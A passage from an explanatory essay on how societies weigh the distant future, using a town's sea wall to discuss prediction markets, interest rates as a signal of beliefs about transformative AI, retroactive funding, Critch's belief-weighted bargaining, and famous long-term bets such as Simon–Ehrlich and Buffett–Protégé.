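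The ratio is a better measure of changes in risk than of the risk itself. If people valued a place at $2 million, a ratio of two would mean a chance of only 1 in 20,000. Hanson would also sell tickets that are valid only if a government adopts some policy, such as a programme to cool the climate, and compare the ratios with and without it. He accepts that ticket sales wouldn't cover the cost and that someone would have to subsidise the scheme.

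One reader objected that people in power would confiscate the tickets in an emergency. Hanson replied that prices remain useful if the refuge has a substantial chance of honouring the tickets, and that policy comparisons are distorted only if this chance depends on the policy. Such comparisons seem sound for many policies, but probably not for one that leads to martial law.

A more serious objection is that the market would rarely correct complacent traders. Someone who overestimates the risk of a disaster loses a little money each year, whereas someone who ignores the risk makes money until the disaster happens. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* suggests betting instead on close calls, such as nuclear accidents or a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon. These happen often enough that traders would lose money for either mistake. But somebody still has to judge how many close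 calls there are for every catastrophe, which bets on close calls can't determine.

### Interest rates as a test

People who expect the world to end can also benefit without a special ticket, by borrowing money and spending it first. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, built a test on this idea. If people expect AI to cause extinction, they have less reason to save. If they expect AI to make them much richer, they also have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. Either belief should raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a simple version,

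real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + *γ* × expected growth,

where *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, *γ* at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and his co-authors use to define a transformation by AI that goes well, would raise it to 31%.

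In their first post on the subject, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Either investors thought such a transformation was unlikely in that time, or the market was badly wrong. The test can't distinguish a boom from a disaster, but it works even if nobody can collect winnings afterwards.

But it needs people who can borrow on a large scale. Someone who expects disaster in ten years can't usually get a thirty-year loan to spend on holidays, and even if they could, one person's borrowing would hardly move interest rates. Large investors could bet on a rise in rates, but they would profit only if other people came to share their view while there was still time to spend the money.

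Rates have risen since, but AI doesn't seem to be the reason. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates for the US have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But over the three-day windows around major AI releases, their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points.

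Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found a similar pattern around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In Chow's framework, this would mean good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. But Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations, such as that AI might shift wealth to rich households that save more of it, or make the government's debt safer. Until economists can tell these explanations apart, interest rates are a poor guide to the chance of catastrophe.

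### Paying for results afterwards

Another way to connect distant dates is retroactive funding. Investors pay for a project now and receive certificates, and a funder later buys the certificates for what the project turned out to be worth. The funder doesn't need to predict the project's value, because the investors have already risked their own money on a prediction.

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecasting site Manifold tried this with 18 small projects related to forecasting. They promised to spend at least $20,000 on the results. After about six months, five judges put a value on each project, and the organisers offered to pay the median.

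At those prices, 17 of the 18 projects lost their investors money. The exception was a series of workshops at the University of Maryland, which attracted 60 students instead of the expected 10 and turned a $300 investment into $7,500. The organisers then offered extra for two other projects they liked. Investors had put in $33,220, and the judges' valuations came to about $21,000, or $31,000 with the extra offers.

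The investors also poorly predicted what the judges would value. They put the most money, $8,000, into subsidies for markets on Polymarket, but the judges thought these added little to the many markets already there. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a page that presents forecasts like a newspaper, although the judges later valued it at $6,000. Its founder had priced it at $20,000, so investors were right not to buy in, but a conventional grant might have supported it.

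The hardest case was an unfinished project in India. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. The organisers offered to let its investors wait and sell later for up to $10,000. Paying afterwards is meant to let funders judge a project by its results instead of a prediction, and six months had been too short for that.

Judging early results instead can be misleading. One of the funded projects, a study by David Rhys-Bernard, found that forecasters strongly overestimate how closely short-run effects match long-run ones.

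The town could promise that in 2056 it will buy certificates in a sea wall, at a price that depends on how much damage the wall has prevented. Investors who put up $20 million today and want 5.234% a year would need to expect a payment of about $92 million. If they thought there was only an even chance that the council of 2056 would keep the promise, they would need an offer of $185 million. They would have good reason to doubt it, because the wall would already be standing and the council would gain little by paying for it.

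The town could remove that doubt by setting the money aside now. At the same interest rate, a fund that will hold $92 million in 2056 needs $20 million today, which is the price of the wall. The scheme's one remaining advantage would be that the town keeps the money if the wall fails. But all of that money would come from today's taxpayers rather than the residents of 2056.

### Who should pay

None of these arrangements determines how much one generation owes another. Arrow and Debreu's efficient outcome depends on what people own when they arrive at the meeting. If the residents of 2055 own the right to a dry harbour, today's residents must pay for the wall or compensate them. If today's residents have the right to do nothing, the residents of 2055 must pay them to build. Trade could be efficient from either starting point, but the prices can't show which is fair.

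The same question underlies the argument about discount rates. Giglio and colleagues describe a dispute over climate policy between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern used a very low rate because he thought people have an ethical duty to later generations, even if they discount the future in their own lives. Nordhaus objected that market rates are much higher, with private capital returning 4% to 6%. House prices can help measure what living buyers will pay for the distant future, but those buyers may be giving their great-grandchildren less than they owe them.

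There is a good argument for using market rates anyway. Suppose a $5 million repair would prevent $100 million of flood damage in 100 years. At 2%, the benefit is worth $13.8 million today, so the town should make the repair. At 4%, it is worth only $2 million. But if the town can really earn 4%, it could invest the $5 million and leave its successors $252 million, enough to pay for the damage with $152 million left over. They would be better off with the fund, at least if the flood killed nobody.

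However, this works only if the council sets up the fund and every later council leaves it alone for a century. If the council uses the 4% rate to reject the repair and then spends the $5 million on a tax cut, the residents of 2126 will be flooded and have no fund to draw on.

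## Settling disagreements between people at different dates

A later council might spend the town's flood fund on something else for either of two reasons. It might think the sea is rising more slowly than the founders expected, or it might agree about the sea but care less about the residents of 2126. The two sides can bet on the factual question of how fast the sea is rising, because a tide gauge will eventually show who was right. The gauge can't settle how much the residents of 2126 should matter, because that is a disagreement about values.

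People with different values can still make a deal. Suppose a wall would cost $1,000 per household. Half the households think it is worth $3,000 to them, for their grandchildren's sake, and the other half think it is worth nothing. If the council charges each household in the first group $2,500 and pays each household in the second group $500, it collects enough to build the wall, and every household comes out $500 ahead by its own standards. The payment only compensates the second group and doesn't change anyone's mind about what the town owes its grandchildren.

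### Betting for control

Suppose two parties, the Builders and the Savers, have an equal say over a harbour fund. The Builders think there is a 90% chance that the sea will rise by at least 15 centimetres before 2040, and the Savers think there is a 30% chance. If they bet $100 at even odds, the Builders expect to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100, or $80, and the Savers expect to gain 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $100, or $40. Both therefore have a reason to accept the bet, although their expectations can't both be right, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

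They could also bet with their say over the fund. In an example from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. If they were only 60% sure, each would expect 18 from the bet and would prefer to split.

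Critch's general result concerns any plan that two parties adopt in advance for someone to carry out on their behalf. The main case Critch had in mind was two countries that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. Each party judges a plan by its own beliefs. Every plan that is Pareto efficient, like the outcome in Arrow and Debreu's economy, maximises

*w*₁ × (party 1's expected benefit) + *w*₂ × (party 2's expected benefit),

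where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the parties' starting weights. In the first term, a future in which the sea rises counts with the Builders' probability of 90%. In the second, it counts with the Savers' 30%. For decisions made after the sea has risen, the plan should therefore weigh the Builders' interests by *w*₁ × 0.9 and the Savers' by *w*₂ × 0.3. In general,

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the party gave to what happened,

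rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%. If both parties start at 50%, the results are:

| Sea level by 2040 | Builders | Savers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 15 cm or more | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or 75% | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 25% |
| Rises by less | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 12.5% | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, or 87.5% |

With a weight of 75%, the Builders get their way unless a decision matters more than three times as much to the Savers. Before 2040, the Builders expect an average weight for themselves of 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 12.5%, or 68.75%. The Savers, using their own probabilities, also expect 68.75% for themselves. The weights change by the same formula as the Kelly bettors' money in the yearly tide market. If the parties had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, which is the older result by the economist John Harsanyi that Critch generalised.

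In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tried the rule on a program that moved around a grid. One party wanted it to reach the first of two goals and believed that its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that one move in five would fail. When every move succeeded, the program headed for the second goal at first but turned towards the first after eight moves. By then, the second party's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or 17%, of its starting value. In another run, the first move failed. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later success could restore it. Anyone who signs such an agreement should therefore avoid claiming to be certain.

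The rule also gives more influence to the better forecaster's values. This shift in weight only carries out a bargain that both sides accepted beforehand. A rising sea is not evidence that the town owes more to its descendants, though Critch notes that a person who followed such a rule might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

The result requires that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the Savers have seen a survey that the Builders haven't, the Builders should want to read it before betting, and might give up some of their weight to do so. The formula also doesn't determine the starting weights. Giving one party everything is efficient too, but the other would never sign. And the parties may not be honest about their beliefs. If the Savers care only about their expected weight, they can raise it from 68.75% to 69.25% by claiming to believe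 43% instead of their actual 30%.

### Agreeing because someone is wrong

Both parties want this bargain only because their forecasts are incompatible. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, compare this kind of agreement to a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each will fight only if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. If both are that confident, they unanimously prefer the duel, though at least one of them must be badly mistaken. This is spurious unanimity, in which a disagreement about facts and a disagreement about values cancel out. The paper argues only that the gentlemen's agreement isn't a reason to approve of the duel, not that society should forbid it.

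They would have society defer to a unanimous view only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They proved that a society following this rule must combine its members' probabilities into one forecast and, separately, their values into one goal. With equal weights, the council would put the chance of the sea-level rise at 60% and keep counting both parties' interests equally after 2040. Under that forecast, the Builders' expected weight from the bet is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, and the Savers' is also 50%, so the extra influence each party expected came entirely from their disagreement.

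Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and count some bets as wasteful. In a story they retell, the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson bet $100 on whether a pillow has a natural or an artificial filling. Each is 90% sure he is right. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner must pay $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain $80 from the bet and spend $45 on the pillow, for a profit of $35. But whoever is right, the loser pays the winner $100 and the two together are $50 poorer.

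Brunnermeier and his co-authors call an outcome belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient by every reasonable forecast, meaning each party's own forecast and every weighted average of them. An observer can judge the pillow bet inefficient without knowing what is in the pillow. The cake bet is also inefficient by this standard if Alice and Bob count equally. Two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30, so the bet loses 10 whatever the chance of red.

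Not every costly bet fails the test. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to the public. Cutting it open then has an expected net benefit of $85 by Bob's forecast (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $50) but an expected net loss of $35 by Joe's, so the test is inconclusive. Similarly, the Builders and Savers waste $5,000 if they pay for a ground survey only to settle a bet, but the money may not be wasted if the council uses the survey to design a wall.

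The criterion assumes that somebody's beliefs are distorted and overrides what both parties say they want, which Brunnermeier and his co-authors admit is paternalistic. Critch argues for allowing the bet because the parties might not cooperate without it. If the Builders and Savers would otherwise split the fund and each build half a wall, a bet that wastes a little could still be better.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a milder test. They contrast two people who swap an apple for a banana with two who bet on the price of oil. The trades are mathematically the same, but a forecast of the oil price can be mistaken, while a taste in fruit can't. A trade passes their test if both people want it and some single forecast would justify it for both. In one example, an inventor thinks her company has a 90% chance of making $10 million, and an investor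 thinks the chance is 30%. The investor puts up the $1 million at risk in return for half the profit. Even at 30%, the investor expects to make 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million, or $800,000, and the inventor is glad to share the risk. The deal passes because the 30% forecast would justify it for both of them.

The bet over the harbour fund fails this test. Only the Builders can expect more than half the weight if the chance of the sea-level rise is above 60%, and only the Savers can if it is below 60%. An agreement to share the cost of a wall could pass if, for example, both parties would accept it when the chance is 60%.

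Agreement on a probability may be misleading. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes an objection called complementary ignorance, in which people agree only because each lacks what the others know. Suppose a wall will fail only if the ground is soft and the waves are unusually high, and each condition has a 10% chance. The geologist has found that the ground is soft, and the harbour master has found that the waves are high. Each puts the chance of failure at 10%, so both support the wall. If they shared their findings, they would know that it is certain to fail.

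### When the losers' successors refuse

Suppose the sea rises by only 10 centimetres before 2040 and the Builders' weight falls to 12.5%. The Builders of 2040 may be new members who made no forecast, and they would gain by demanding their half back. In their grid, Desai and his co-authors saw the second party's estimate of its own future reward fall sharply once the program turned towards the first goal. Such a fall could also tempt a real party to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, accept that such a contract helps only if the parties still uphold it after its bets are settled. They leave to future work the case in which the parties keep some control over whoever acts for them.

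A smaller bet may last longer. Suppose either party could leave the agreement after losing and still keep 30% of the influence. An agreement that gives the loser less than 30% would then collapse, but one that gives the winner 70% and the loser 30% might hold. The Builders would expect an average weight of 66% and the Savers 58%, so each would still expect more than half.

### When the two sides never meet

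The residents of 2055 can't join this agreement because in 2026 most of them have no beliefs for the formula to use. The council could give them a weight and appoint someone to forecast for them, but the bet would then be between two groups of living people.

Time also removes the disagreement that makes a bet possible. Two people can bet only while neither knows the outcome, and by 2055 anyone will be able to look up how far the sea had risen by 2040. The residents of 2055 will therefore have no factual question left to bet on with the councillors of 2026, even if some legal arrangement could connect them. They may still disagree with the councillors, who will be dead by then, about how to use the fund.

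Somebody or something therefore has to represent the absent side. An endowment provides the money. A trust provides trustees who are legally bound to follow its founders' instructions, for example to spend three-quarters of the fund on sea defences if the sea has risen by 15 centimetres before 2040, and an eighth if it hasn't. A constitution can make it harder for later councils to dissolve the trust, though a large enough majority can usually amend the constitution. These arrangements let the founders' forecasts guide spending after their deaths. But the founders choose the instructions, so the residents of 2055 get only the protection that earlier people decided to give them.

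### What famous wagers settled

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on the prices of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ehrlich expected population growth to make resources scarce, and Simon expected people to find more of them or invent substitutes. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth of each metal. Simon would pay them the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, and they would pay him the difference if it was lower. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

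The bet settled what had happened to five prices in one decade, but not the larger dispute. Ehrlich kept his view of population growth, and he would have won the same bet in many other decades of the twentieth century. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon bets on 15 other trends, including global temperature and cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare. They disagreed about which facts mattered, and people have to agree on that before they can bet.

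Warren Buffett made a better-known bet with the investment firm Protégé Partners. He predicted that a fund tracking the S&P 500 would outperform five funds of hedge funds from 2008 to 2017, after all fees. Long Now Foundation's *Warren Buffett wins million dollar long bet* reports that the index fund returned 7.1% a year, while Protégé's choices averaged 2.2%. Ted Seides, who had made the bet for Protégé, conceded several months early, saying, "For all intents and purposes, the game is over. I lost" (Morningstar, *Warren Buffett wins $1 million bet*).

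People can concede a bet without changing their minds about the wider question. Institutional Investor's *Can Warren Buffett stay on top in $1 million investment bet* quotes a paper that Protégé published in 2015, when it was well behind. The firm attributed hedge funds' poor years to stimulus from central banks and doubted that losing the bet would prove hedge funds a bad investment over a full cycle. Buffett thought similar results were almost certain to recur. Both sides could explain the ten years of returns, so those returns couldn't show which view was right.

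Bets between scientists in the same field may come closer to settling the underlying question. Wired describes two astronomers who conceded long-running bets to a colleague, George Djorgovski, when the theorists they had backed had not prevailed by the agreed date. One of them paid in wine worth as much as 100 gallons of petrol. Nobody had to hold the stakes because the bettors were alive and had reputations to protect among people who knew the terms, conditions that a coastal town in the 2050s couldn't rely on.

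### Who holds the stakes

Buffett and Protégé used Long Bets, a public register of predictions run by the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco. Kevin Kelly, who founded Long Bets with Stewart Brand in 2002, describes its purpose in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* as encouraging responsible predictions and long-term thinking. Each prediction must run for at least two years, with no maximum. The winnings go to a charity named by the winner, which avoids gambling laws. This also helps if a bettor dies, since Business Insider points out that a charity can still use the money as the winner intended a hundred years later.

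The Long Now Foundation's *Rules of Long Bets* requires each side to donate at least $200 to the foundation at the start. The foundation invests the money, keeps half of the growth and judges the outcome. If the winner has died and the money must go to a different charity, the foundation chooses one.

This is an expensive way to hold money for a long time. *Long Term Bets* calculates the cost of a thirty-year bet if investments return 4% a year on top of 2% inflation. Each dollar staked grows to $5.87, but the charity gets $3.44, so the foundation's share is 41%. A trusted friend could hold the stakes for less, but may die before the bet is settled. Two people could also agree by email and pay nobody, but the loser's heirs may ignore the agreement.

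The register has attracted few bets. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* counted 29 by February 2017, of which nine had finished. The 19 open bets other than Buffett's had total stakes of $41,800. The essay attributes this to neglect of the website, low returns and a rule that every bet must be at even odds. Under that rule, two people who put the chance of a flood at 90% and 60% can't bet against each other, because both would want to bet that it happens. If the stakes earn 3% a year and shares return 7%, even a certain win yields less than holding shares once a bet runs longer than about 18 years.

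The longest bet on the register runs from 2002 to 2150. A commenter quoted in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* points out that both bettors will be dead by then and that few trustees would serve for 150 years to look after $1,000. An institution can look after the money alongside its many other duties, but then the bet depends on the institution's survival.

Buffett's bet also shows why whoever holds the stakes may need to change how they are invested. Each side put in about $320,000, and together they bought a bond that would be worth $1 million at the end of 2017. Interest rates then fell, and according to Fortune's *Buffett pulls ahead in wager against hedge funds* (2013), the bond was worth almost $1 million by 2012. The two sides agreed to sell it and moved the money into shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's company. His chosen charity, Girls Inc. of Omaha, eventually received $2.2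 million. Accounts differ on who held the original stake. Fortune's *The Warren Buffett hedge fund bet tightens* (2011) reports that the foundation held the bond, but *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* says Buffett didn't let it hold the money.

A trust for the residents of 2055 would need a similar power to change its investments, or it might be stuck with a poor one for thirty years. Buffett and Protégé could use that power safely because each could stop the other from misusing it. The residents of 2055 can't object to what trustees do in 2035, so a court or some other outside body would have to approve the changes on their behalf.
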